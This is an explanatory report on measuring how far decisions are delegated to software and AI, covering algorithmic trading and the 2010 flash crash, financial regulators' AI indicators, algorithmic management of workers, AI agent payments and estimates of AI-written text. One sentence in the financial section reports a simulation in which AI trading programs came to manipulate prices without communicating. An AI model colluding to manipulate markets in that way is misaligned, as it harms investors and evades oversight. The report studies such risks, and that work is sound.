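On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several percent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. According to the SEC and CFTC report *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a fund company had decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. It used an execution algorithm set to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

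The setting created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and were soon trading them back and forth with one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The algorithm responded to the extra volume by selling faster, although few new buyers had appeared. It finished selling in about 20 minutes. In the year before the crash, the same company had made another sale at least as large, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that took account of price and time. The share of trading delegated to algorithms would differ little between a careful setting and a reckless one.

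The fall in the E-mini stopped when CME's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices began to rise. In the share market, many firms' programs had shut themselves off when prices moved too far, and staff had to judge whether it was safe to restart them. So few real offers were left that some shares traded at a cent. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Nobody could have intervened by hand during those 14 seconds. People regained control partly through a program they had written in advance and partly by cancelling trades afterwards.

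The share of volume gave no warning of the 2010 flash crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders accounted for about 34 percent of E-mini volume over the three days before the crash and about 29 percent on the day. The causes are still in dispute. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had used a modified program to place large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. How much he contributed to the crash is unclear, but here too a person had chosen what the software would do.

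The Bank of England found that trading pauses at CME may have amplified a sudden fall in sterling in October 2016, according to Fi-Desk. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concludes that algorithms have improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types may make periods of stress worse. A two-year average of the share of trading done by algorithms reflects normal conditions almost entirely.

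### What financial regulators propose to monitor

If many firms' newer AI systems react to the same information in the same way, they could all sell at once. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined this possibility in November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Researchers at the Wharton School have simulated AI programs that trade with one another, and 凤凰网 reports that the programs could end up manipulating prices without communicating.

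The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, has drawn up a list of possible indicators. FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey of its members, which received 28 responses in all, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most of the indicators measure adoption or dependence on suppliers:

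- inventories of AI uses, sorted by activity, type of AI and importance to the firm;
- the share of institutions that use AI, by size and type of use;
- the number of critical AI services that depend on a single provider;
- the number of institutions that use each of the main pre-trained models;
- patents, job advertisements and technology spending, as substitutes where direct data are missing.

Two other FSB indicators concern delegation itself. One is the level of autonomy of AI models in key markets, including automated trading strategies, credit decisions and the allocation of assets. The other is the degree of automated decision-making, meaning how far firms keep a person involved or let the system decide. The FSB gives no unit or scale for either, so two countries could adopt both and still produce figures that cannot be compared. The UK's 2024 survey shows one way to measure automated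 decision-making. Firms reported that 55 percent of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. Every use counts equally in that figure, whether the tool sorts complaints or prices mortgages.

The FSB describes large gaps in monitoring. Authorities do not share a definition of AI, and firms disagree on whether a bought model that they have modified counts as their own. Fewer than half of the authorities collect monitoring data every year, and none collects it more often. Authorities struggle to establish which AI services are critical, and often rely on the firms' own judgement. There is no direct indicator of correlated trading, and nobody has a measure of how AI models interact or stress tests that would reveal it. The FSB has so far seen little evidence that AI has caused correlated trading.

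One of the more promising methods in the FSB's report uses chatbot outages to detect reliance on AI, so it does not require firms to report their use. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, in the variability of returns and in the gap between buying and selling prices. The findings suggest that investors' decisions partly depended on ChatGPT even where a person placed every order, a form of reliance that a count of automated orders would miss.

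A bank can forbid AI to decide trades and still depend on a supplier's risk model that nobody at the bank could check. In the 2026 UK survey, third parties provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and only 24 percent of firms claimed a deep understanding of such systems, according to 凤凰网. About 81 percent relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances of safety.

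### How to read a high, flat share

In currency futures, the automated share of trading rose only from 82.7 to 84.4 percent between the two periods that Haynes and Roberts compare. A share that high shows dependence, because most trading would stop if the programs did, and firms may no longer employ people with the skills to take over. Although an exchange can pause its market for five seconds, it can't easily go back to running it by hand.

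The flat share is weak evidence that delegation has stopped growing. The share has little room left to rise because it can't exceed 100 percent, but the work that algorithms do can keep changing. Suppose a bank replaces a program that sells on a fixed schedule with a learning system that also chooses what to sell. Its automated share stays at 100 percent, although the bank has handed over the most important decision. A firm could also take back control, by tightening the limits on its algorithms and requiring staff to approve every strategy, without changing the share.

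The futures series does well on four of the five points for checking a measure. It counts contracts as a share of everything traded at one exchange, it uses records that the traders do not control, and the CFTC's staff updated it about every two years up to 2019. It fails on the fifth point, real authority, because the records show that a program placed an order but not whether a person or a program decided that the position was worth holding.

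## How many workers are managed by algorithms

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do all or part of a job that human managers used to do. The software may assign tasks, set schedules, monitor and rate work, reward or penalise people, and sometimes dismiss them. Researchers have to ask managers and workers how common this is, because the software's instructions to staff are not recorded the way an exchange records every order from a trading program.

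Algorithmic management began in food delivery and ride-hailing and has since reached cleaning, care work and translation, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

### From data to an instruction

A delivery app might have three available couriers and a meal that will be ready in 10 minutes. The app estimates how long each courier would take to reach the restaurant. It gives each courier one point for every minute they would wait there and two for every minute the food would wait, then sends the order to the courier with the fewest points.

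| Courier | Travel time | Courier waits | Food waits | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 min | 6 min | 0 min | 6 |
| Ben | 9 min | 1 min | 0 min | 1 |
| Carla | 12 min | 0 min | 2 min | 4 |

Ben gets the order. Suppose he takes three minutes longer than the program predicted. The program lowers his punctuality score, and couriers with low scores choose their shifts last. The program has now assigned a task, monitored it, rated the worker and penalised him without a manager looking at any of this. But people at the company chose the rules, including the one that counts a minute of cooling food twice as much as a minute of a courier's time.

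None of this requires AI. The estimate of 10 minutes might come from a machine-learning model or from a simple average of the restaurant's past orders.

A formula like this accounts only for what its designers include. *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, cites a Swedish transport case in which the scheduling program optimised pick-ups and drop-offs but did not account for workers' need for meals and toilet breaks. The study also describes warehouses where continuous monitoring of picking speed and breaks can take away workers' control over their pace.

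### What employers report

The most detailed employer survey comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports on telephone interviews with 6,047 mid-level managers between June and August 2024. The managers worked at firms with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States.

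The survey covers 15 uses of software: four for instructing workers, seven for monitoring them and four for evaluating them. A firm counts as a user if it has a tool for at least one of these uses. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarizes the results and gives these shares of firms.

| Tools | United States | Four EU countries (average) | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
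| Any of the 15 | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Instruction, such as allocating schedules or tasks | 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitoring, such as tracking hours or location | 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluation, such as setting targets or rewarding performance | 90% | 35% | 11% |

Overall use varies little across the four European countries, from 76 percent of firms in Italy to 81 percent in France. The use of evaluation tools varies more, with 27 percent of firms using them in Italy and 40 percent in France.

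Fewer firms use the more intrusive tools, at least outside the United States. In the European countries, 44 percent of firms use software to track working time, but only 15 percent track the speed of work and 5 percent track fatigue or alertness, according to De Micheli and colleagues. Across all six countries, 23 percent of firms use software to reward good performance and 14 percent use it to penalize poor performance.

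More than three quarters of US managers reported at least ten of the 15 tools. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a statement from the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD, reports that 55 percent of US firms monitor the content or tone of conversations, compared with 6 percent in Europe and 8 percent in Japan. US firms may really use these tools more, since the law restricts them less. But US managers may also have been more willing to answer yes to every item on a long list, and a survey of managers alone can't rule that out.

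### What workers report

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed workers in all 27 EU countries in 2024 and 2025. *The Algorithmic Workplace*, a Social Europe article by members of the research team, puts the number of respondents at 70,316. More than 90 percent of workers use digital devices and about a third use AI for work. Digital monitoring is common, especially of working hours and of entry and exit, but algorithmic management is less so. A door that logs when an employee arrives only collects data, while a program that uses those logs to cut her shifts takes over part of a manager's job. The OECD's definition of algorithmic management includes both.

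Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions, ran a survey in 2024. Based on that survey, its *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) reports that a computer program monitors the performance of 19 percent of EU employees, allocates the tasks of 18 percent and determines the working hours of 10 percent.

De Micheli and colleagues used the same Eurofound survey and concluded that algorithmic management affects 42.3 percent of workers. They probably included weaker answers as well, whereas Eurofound's *A new world of work* includes only workers who said that a program does these things "to a large or some extent", and gives 17, 16 and 10 percent for the three practices. Those shares add up to 43 percent, so 42.3 percent of workers could have at least one of the three only if almost nobody had two. That is unlikely, because monitoring and task allocation are most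 common in the same sectors.

The choice also affects which workers appear to be managed by software. De Micheli and colleagues find that 47 percent of managers are subject to algorithmic management, which is above the average for all workers, while Eurofound's 2026 report places managers among the groups with lower levels of it. Both find it widespread among clerical workers and in finance, although it is usually associated with delivery couriers.

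### Why the two kinds of survey disagree

In an employer survey, a firm that uses one tool for a few people counts as much as a firm that manages everyone by software. Suppose a town has ten furniture retailers with 200 employees each. Eight of them each use software to schedule their 12 warehouse workers, and nobody else's work is affected. In a second town, one logistics company schedules all of its 1,000 employees by software, while nine small shops with 20 employees each use none.

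| | Furniture town | Logistics town |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use a tool | 8 of 10 (80%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Workers whom it schedules | 96 of 2,000 (4.8%) | 1,000 of 1,180 (85%) |

The OECD's 79 percent and Eurofound's 10 to 19 percent fit the pattern of the furniture town, but employer surveys do not always give the higher figure. ESENER, an EU survey of workplace risks, found in 2024 that only 14.5 percent of firms used algorithmic management. The survey included very small firms, 13 percent of which used it, compared with 28 percent of large firms. Because large firms employ many more people each, the share of workers affected can easily exceed the share of firms.

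The wording of the question probably affects estimates even more than firm size does. In Germany in 2024, 78 percent of firms used algorithmic management according to the OECD survey and 16.5 percent according to ESENER. De Micheli and colleagues attribute the gap to the OECD's broader question, which was about "software to partially or fully automate" monitoring and other tasks. The ESENER question was about "machines, systems or computers" that monitor performance. Country rankings also differ between surveys of workers. Denmark comes first in Eurofound's data, with 70.1 percent by De Micheli and colleagues' count, but is below the EU average in a Eurobarometer survey from the same year.

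Workers also can't report a program they don't know about, so surveys of workers probably understate the total, especially for monitoring, which can happen without the worker noticing. Many managers believe their staff know about the tools, but surveys of workers suggest that a substantial number don't.

### Rules or AI, advice or orders

None of these figures measures management by AI. The OECD notes that the tools are "not necessarily AI-powered", and the Eurofound question refers only to a computer program. De Micheli and colleagues define algorithmic management as the use of AI to automate managers' work. Their 42.3 percent figure does not match that definition, because it comes from surveys that had no questions about AI.

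A newer survey has the same difficulty. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an October 2026 Eurobarometer in which 42 percent of small and medium-sized EU companies, including those just above the usual size limit, used "AI or algorithmic management". A company could be counted as a user if it only had a chatbot that drafts job advertisements. The similarity to the 42.3 percent figure is a coincidence, because that figure is a share of workers, not companies.

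The surveys also do not separate tools that advise managers from tools that give workers orders. De Micheli and colleagues distinguish three degrees of delegation. In assisted management, a program shows a manager performance figures and she decides what to do. In augmented management, it proposes a schedule and she approves it. In automated management, it issues the schedule itself. The researchers conclude that most current tools assist or augment managers. But the survey wording, "partially or fully automate", covers at least the last two degrees, and an employee who receives a schedule on her phone may not know whether a manager read it first.

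### What managers say about overruling the tools

The OECD's summary includes managers' opinions of the tools but no override rate. Sixty percent of managers who use the tools think the tools improve their decisions, citing more information, speed and autonomy to decide. But nearly two thirds have at least one concern. The most common is unclear accountability when a decision is wrong (28 percent), followed by difficulty following the tool's logic and inadequate protection of workers' health (27 percent each).

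A manager who can't follow the logic of a recommendation can still reject it, but she has little to go on except her own knowledge of the team, so her formal authority to overrule it may not amount to real authority. The gain in autonomy suggests that these tools may also increase managers' authority, by showing them what is happening and letting them settle matters they used to refer to their superiors. Only a record of what managers changed, and why, could show which effect is larger.

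### The Platform Work Directive

European law may produce better records for one group of workers. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who find work through digital platforms. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists its main rights concerning algorithms:

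- information about the automated systems that a platform uses;
- human review of significant decisions;
- a way to contest decisions that affect working conditions.

The Directive also prohibits platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state, and it requires that a person make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The requirement for a human decision protects workers only if that person looks into the case instead of simply approving the software's recommendation.

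Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline to implement the Directive, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of it. Unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026).

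Where the Platform Work Directive applies, platforms must report how many people work through them and on what contractual terms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including mandatory data sharing requirements*. Labour authorities can ask for clarification. These reports could improve on the estimate of about 43 million platform workers in the EU, though someone who drives for two companies might appear twice. The reports would not count the decisions that software makes.

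If authorities collected the results of the human reviews to which workers have a right, they could calculate something closer to an override rate. Suppose a platform's software makes a million significant decisions in a year, workers contest 2,000 and reviewers reverse 500. Reviewers would have overturned a quarter of the contested decisions but only 0.05 percent of all decisions. Neither figure shows how many of the other 998,000 were wrong, since workers may not contest a decision if they fear losing work or do not know that a program made it.

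### A proposal for all workplaces

Most people managed by software are ordinary employees, whom the Directive does not cover. In December 2025 the European Parliament's resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) made recommendations to the European Commission on the subject. The Commission has since made algorithmic management one of five priority areas for a planned Quality Jobs Act, according to its *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026).

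The law firm DLA Piper's briefing *The EU Quality Jobs Act* notes that the Commission has not confirmed whether it will propose one directive or several laws. Pape's (2026) briefing for the European Parliament, *Towards a quality jobs act*, adds that the Commission may not propose new measures in all five areas. The responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped that the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December 2026. Aloisi and De Stefano want the proposal to give workers the right to know which systems their employer uses and what data and criteria shape important decisions. If employers also had to report that information to an authority, researchers could count the systems and the people subject to them without relying on anyone's memory.

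### What repeated surveys could track

Repeated surveys with the same questions could show whether software is moving from recording hours to setting them, or from rewarding staff to penalising them. The Joint Research Centre's policy brief describes the 2024–25 survey as a follow-up to an exploratory one in Germany and Spain in 2022–23. The OECD survey was the first of its kind, so it provides a baseline but no trend.

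Surveys need to keep their questions the same to measure change over time, because differences in what they count can be larger than the change itself. De Micheli and colleagues project that the share of workers subject to algorithmic management could rise from 42.3 to 55.5 percent in the medium term, an increase of about 13 percentage points. Eurofound reports 19 percent for the most common function in the same survey, which is about 23 points below their 42.3 percent.

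Separate figures for each function would also be more informative than one total, because the functions seem to affect people differently. Eurofound finds that job strain, in which the demands of a job exceed the support and freedom it offers, is more common among employees managed by software. The association is strongest for scheduling and performance monitoring and weakest for task allocation. Among employees already under strain, monitoring is associated with more exhaustion and conflict between work and family. These associations come from a single survey, and they may arise because employers monitor stressful jobs more.

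Even a good series would miss changes in the degree of delegation. If a supermarket stops having a manager approve the program's schedules, its staff will still answer that a program determines their hours, and the supermarket will still count as a user. Researchers could ask managers how many of the last ten schedules they changed before sending them out, or get this from the scheduling software's logs. They would also need to ask how long managers spent checking each schedule.

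## Purchases and payments made by AI agents

When an AI agent buys something, at least one company records the amount, the seller and the time, because money has to reach the seller. Some newer payment systems also record what the shopper allowed the agent to do. Scheduling software, by contrast, may keep no record of who decided a shift.

So far the amounts are small. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents over the four days from Black Friday to Cyber Monday in 2026. That is about 0.05 percent of the more than $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe handled over the same period in 2025.

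### From instruction to payment

Worldline, a payments company, gives the example of a shopper who tells her agent to buy limited-edition sneakers from one shop as soon as they go on sale, if they cost less than €250. She could do this under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules by which software proves that a shopper has authorised a payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes, one for a shopper who is present at the end of the purchase and one for a shopper who has left.

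| Step | Shopper present | Shopper absent |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | She asks for the sneakers | She asks for the sneakers |
| Spending limit | Optional, since she will see the price | She signs a limit of €250 and any other constraints |
| Search and choice | The agent fills a basket | The agent fills a basket |
| Authorisation | She sees the exact basket and price, and signs | The agent signs, and software checks the basket against her constraints |
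| Settlement | The shop's payment processor takes the money and issues a receipt | The same |

AP2 calls a signed permission a mandate. A shopper who stays to the end signs two closed mandates, which cover one exact purchase. The Checkout Mandate proves to the shop that the agent may buy this basket, and the Payment Mandate proves to her wallet provider and the card network that it may pay. A shopper who leaves signs open mandates instead, which contain only her constraints. The agent later signs the closed mandates with its own digital key, and the companies involved check them against the open ones. AP2's *Flow Examples* explains that if the shop can't tell whether a basket satisfies the constraints, it can bring her back to approve the purchase herself.

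Both mandates also contain a hash of the shop's signed checkout, which is a short code computed from the checkout data that would change if anyone altered the price or the shoe size. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts can therefore show what the shopper approved and what each company accepted. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so no language model may run the screen where she signs.

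Other systems handle the shopper's approval differently. Stripe's Link wallet requires the shopper to approve every request to spend, then gives the agent a single-use card number or a similar token. Stripe plans to let people set spending limits and choose when agents may act without approval, according to its *Giving agents the ability to pay*. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and Stripe, lets a user complete a purchase inside a chat, with the shop providing its checkout to the assistant. Visa can tie a card token to one agent and one purpose, according to its *Agentic Commerce*, and Mastercard reports live transactions around the world through its Agent Pay programme.

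### What a mandate shows about authority

AP2's two modes resemble the approver and observer roles from the scale of agent autonomy. Anyone who held the mandates could count how many purchases a person approved and how many they left to the agent. That count would measure delegation more directly than the futures records or the surveys of algorithmic management do.

The mode is still a coarse measure of delegation. The sneaker buyer lets her agent decide almost nothing except when to buy, while another shopper might sign a mandate for "a birthday present for my sister, up to €100" and leave nearly everything to the agent. Both purchases count as "human not present". The constraints would show the difference, but AP2 requires agents to disclose only those that a company needs for its check, which protects the shopper's privacy but hides the most informative part of the record.

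In one variant of AP2, the company that provides the agent signs for the shopper with its own key after getting her consent, so everyone else has to trust that company's account of what she agreed to. Even a shopper who is present may approve the first basket she sees. She then has formal authority over a choice the agent made when it discarded the alternatives.

### How large the payments are

The $20 million covers only purchases through Stripe, and agents also buy through other payment processors. It also does not show how many orders agents placed. Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud, reports that agents' orders averaged $218 this season, compared with $98 for direct purchases. If Stripe's average was similar, agents placed about 92,000 orders through it.

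The x402 protocol lets software pay other software for data or computing as it uses them, usually in sums well below a dollar. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a study for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, counts 198.9 million of these payments, worth $52.7 million in total, since May 2025. The table converts this to a quarterly average and compares it separately with Visa's quarterly volume, taken from the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

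| Measure | Agents or x402 | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent orders at Stripe, by value, four days | $20 million | $40 billion, all payments in 2025 | 0.05% |
| Agent orders at Stripe, by number, four days | about 92,000 (estimate) | 578 million, all payments in 2025 | 0.016% |
| All x402 payments, by value, per quarter | about $10 million | $3.7 trillion at Visa | 0.0003% |
| All x402 payments, by number, per quarter | about 37 million | 66 billion at Visa | 0.06% |

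The total of 578 million comes from FF News' *Businesses on Stripe Processed More Than $40 Billion*. Both Stripe comparisons use the previous year's totals, so the true shares for 2026 are probably a little lower. For x402, the ratio by number of payments is about 200 times the ratio by value, so a company that wanted machine payments to look important would quote the ratio by number.

The low share is weak evidence about how much people will delegate to agents in two years, because buying through agents is new and growing quickly. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that agents' orders in the week of Black Friday were 197 times their level in the 2025 season, but gives no count for either year. If agents' orders at Stripe had grown by the same factor at a constant average price, they would have been worth only about $100,000 the year before. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research,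 told the *New York Times* that the technology is three months old and that people who try it seem to come back. Meta launched Muse, the agent with the most orders on Forter's network, in September 2026.

In 2025 Visa predicted that millions of consumers would use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season. The roughly 92,000 orders at Stripe, a large processor, over the weekend make that look doubtful, though they cover only part of the market and a small part of the year. In September 2026 Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said that people were shopping with AI but not yet giving agents control of payments (PYMNTS, *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*, 2026).

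### Visits, referrals and other stand-ins

Most published figures about "agentic" shopping do not measure purchases by agents. Forter distinguishes between visits by people who click through from an AI assistant, sales in which AI played any part, and orders that an agent placed. Only the last measures delegation of the purchase itself, and the first two are much larger.

Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) cites early Adobe data for the 2026 season showing that referrals from AI to retail sites rose by more than 150 percent in a year. In these cases, a person still visits the site and decides whether to buy. Nawrocki (2025) described an earlier rise of more than 800 percent in such visits as consumers "using agentic AI". The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) bases its title partly on the one in five shoppers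 who started their shopping with AI, but that figure doesn't measure whether a person or an AI completed the purchase.

Traffic from AI shopping agents is an imperfect substitute for data on their purchases, because an agent can visit many shops and buy from one or none. This traffic quadrupled in a month on the retail software platform commercetools, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week*. An update that made each agent compare 120 shops instead of 30 could produce the same increase without any additional purchases. Shops themselves struggle to link agents' visits to sales. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) describes a shopper whose agent finds her a new retailer and who then completes the purchase elsewhere.

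Surveys of use have the same weakness. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54 percent of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23 percent trust it to handle transactions for them. The lower figure measures trust, and far fewer people seem to have let AI handle a transaction.

Some real payments should be left out as well, including those made in controlled trials. Visa's early figure of "hundreds" of agent transactions came from such trials with partners. Standing orders for rent should be left out because a person decided the payee, the amount and the date. A count of all payments made without a person present would consist mostly of rent and subscriptions. A company's bill for running AI models should also be left out, because people are making that payment.

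### A public ledger that can't identify agents

x402 should be the easiest of these systems to measure, because anyone can read its payments on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The protocol revives an error code, 402, that the web's designers reserved in the 1990s for paid content. A program asks a server for some data, and the server replies with the code and a price. The program repeats its request with a signed authorisation, and an intermediary checks this and records the payment on the ledger. No person approves anything along the way.

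The ledger can't show whether an AI agent or a simple script made the payment, because both leave the same record. Hodge therefore worked by elimination. He removed payments from addresses to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. About half of the $52.7 million remained. He then applied two tests to the remaining $25.6 million:

- The permissive test counts any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size, on the assumption that an agent tries different services while a script keeps buying the same one.
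- The strict test also requires the pattern to last for months, and the payer to have used several sellers or signed up to a public register of agents.

The share that appears to come from agents is 7.5 percent on the first test and 0.6 percent on the second, or between about $150,000 and $1.9 million over 16 months. Hodge concedes that the tests may miss agents that do a single job and always pay the same price.

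Much of the rest may not be commerce. Some users pay themselves or a partner to make a service look busy, a practice called wash trading. The data company Artemis classed an average of 64 percent of x402 payments between November 2025 and February 2026 as artificial, according to Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon*. Artemis keeps its exact method secret so that projects can't evade it, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the result. CryptoRank's *Analysts temper hype on x402, agentic AI commerce growth* lists three counts of x402's volume over 30 days, all of which could draw on the same public ledger: $24 million from the protocol's own site, about $3 million from the data company Allium and less than $2 million from Artemis.

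A joint analysis by Visa and Artemis puts the volume up to April 2026 at $15.0 million across 109.6 million payments, excluding artificial activity and tests. Visa's summary says the average payment is a fraction of a cent, but those totals give about 14 cents. A later estimate put the volume at $19 million, with about 4,000 wallets accounting for about 90 percent of the spending, according to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*.

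### Could this become the best-measured form of delegation?

Payments have a combination of advantages for measuring delegation that loans, work shifts and share trades lack. They are measured in a common unit, several companies keep a record of each one, and a mandate can show whether a person approved it. If every agent used a protocol with mandates and every company published its totals, the share of consumer spending delegated to agents would be a routine statistic.

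Agents are currently moving away from protocols. In the week of 7 September 2026, 15 percent of agents' orders on Forter's network went through shops' ordinary web pages, where the agent fills in the forms as a person would. By the week of 23 November, the share was 80 percent, mostly because of Muse and xAI's Grok. Agents' total orders grew about sixteenfold over roughly the same period, so orders through protocols grew only about fourfold. Anyone who relied on protocol records would have missed most of the increase. Forter also tries to recognise agents on web pages, but it could miss an agent that behaves enough like a person. PYMNTS's *How 23% of Merchants Captured Retail’s Next Agentic Commerce Advantage* (2026) suggests that most shops are less able than Forter to recognise agents, since only 23 percent can clearly identify demand from them.

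Shops' policies also affect the number of purchases agents make. Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). If Amazon allowed them, that number could jump even if people were no more willing to delegate.

Commercial secrecy is a harder obstacle to measuring agents' purchases than technology is. Stripe gave its September data on agents' spending to one news outlet, which published the details for paying subscribers (Konrad, 2026, *Data*). Forter publishes multiples and percentages but no counts, and Mastercard mentions live transactions without saying how many. These companies are competing for the same business, so they have good reason to advertise their growth and conceal their volume. Yang reports in *Stripe’s AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge* that the card networks are worried about Stripe's position.

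Even with full disclosure, adding the companies' figures together would count some purchases more than once. The purchase of one pair of sneakers could appear in the records of the agent's developer, Stripe, Forter and Visa, under a different label in each. A regulator could avoid this by requiring one party, such as the shop's payment processor, to report the number and value of agents' purchases every quarter, separating those a person approved from the rest. The processor would need a reliable marker for agents and would have to keep the mandates. AP2 leaves others to set the rules for keeping them.

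Such a report would still count every approval equally, whether or not the user had checked the order. A wallet provider could use a seeded-error test to estimate how carefully users check. It could occasionally show consenting users a basket with the wrong size or an inflated price, count how many notice, and cancel the order before any money moves.

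## Decisions and official texts drafted by AI

A shopper who approves a basket without reading it risks getting the wrong shoes, but an official who signs a letter refusing housing benefit is making a decision about someone else. The signature does not show how much of that decision came from software.

A housing official might read an application, decide to refuse it and have a chatbot write the letter. A colleague might ask the chatbot whether to refuse, accept its answer and type the letter herself. Checking the wording would detect AI only in the first letter, although only the second official delegated the decision. Checking the signatures would detect no delegation in either case, because an official signed each letter.

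### Estimating the AI-written share of many texts

People do barely better than chance at telling AI-written text from human text, and software that judges single documents is unreliable too. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates what fraction of a large collection of documents was written or substantially changed by AI, using only how often certain words occur in the collection.

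The method needs two sets of reference texts. The first dates from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so people almost certainly wrote it. To produce the second, the researchers give a language model the same instructions that the human writers had. They then treat the new texts as a mixture:

(1 − α)P + αQ

Here P is the pattern of words in human text, Q is the pattern in AI text, and α is the fraction that came from AI.

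A toy example needs only one word. Say that "pivotal" appears in 1 percent of human sentences and 11 percent of AI sentences. A ministry publishes 10,000 new sentences, and 300 of them (3 percent) contain the word. Then

(1 − α) × 1% + α × 11% = 3%

which gives α = 2/10, or 20 percent. About 2,000 of the sentences came from AI, but the calculation can't show which ones. The word should appear in 220 of the AI sentences and 80 of the human ones. Anyone who blamed AI for every "pivotal" would be wrong 80 times out of 300, and would miss the other 1,780 AI sentences.

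The real method uses many words at once. The 2024 study used all adjectives except technical terms, because some had suddenly become much more common. In reviews for one AI conference, "meticulous" was about 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence as before. For each sentence, the researchers calculate how probable its particular set of present and absent adjectives would be in human text and in AI text. The estimate is the value of α that makes the whole collection most probable, which is the value that maximises

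L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)]

where xᵢ is the *i*-th sentence. With a single word, this gives the same answer as the toy example.

The result depends on the reference texts. If the ministry's staff had always used "pivotal" in 2 percent of their sentences, the same 3 percent would imply an AI share of only 11 percent. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) tests for this problem in academic papers by comparing an estimate based on a single pooled set of reference texts with one based on separate sets for each country and field. It also applies the method to papers from 2021, where any AI share above zero must be an error.

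### Complaints, press releases, job advertisements and UN texts

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the widest application so far. It covers 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 537,413 company press releases, 304.3 million LinkedIn job advertisements and 15,919 press releases from United Nations country teams.

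| Texts | End of data | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about financial companies | August 2024 | 17.7% |
| Press releases on Newswire | September 2024 | 23.8% |
| Press releases on PRNewswire | September 2024 | 16.5% |
| Job advertisements, all firms | October 2023 | about 3% |
| Job advertisements, firms founded after 2015 that rarely hire | October 2023 | 14.1% |
| UN press releases | third quarter of 2024 | 13.7% |

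Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of human and AI text in known proportions. Its estimates of the AI share were slightly too high every time, by up to about 3 percentage points for complaints and press releases. Based on those tests, the true shares were probably nearer 16 percent for complaints, 21 percent for Newswire and 11 percent for the UN.

The method also undercounts AI text by an unknown amount, because it misses text that a person has edited heavily and may miss text from newer models that write more like people. This makes the slow growth measured after late 2023 hard to interpret. Most people who wanted to write with AI may already have been doing so, or AI text may have become harder to detect. The data are now two to three years old, so they're more useful as a baseline than as a guide to the present.

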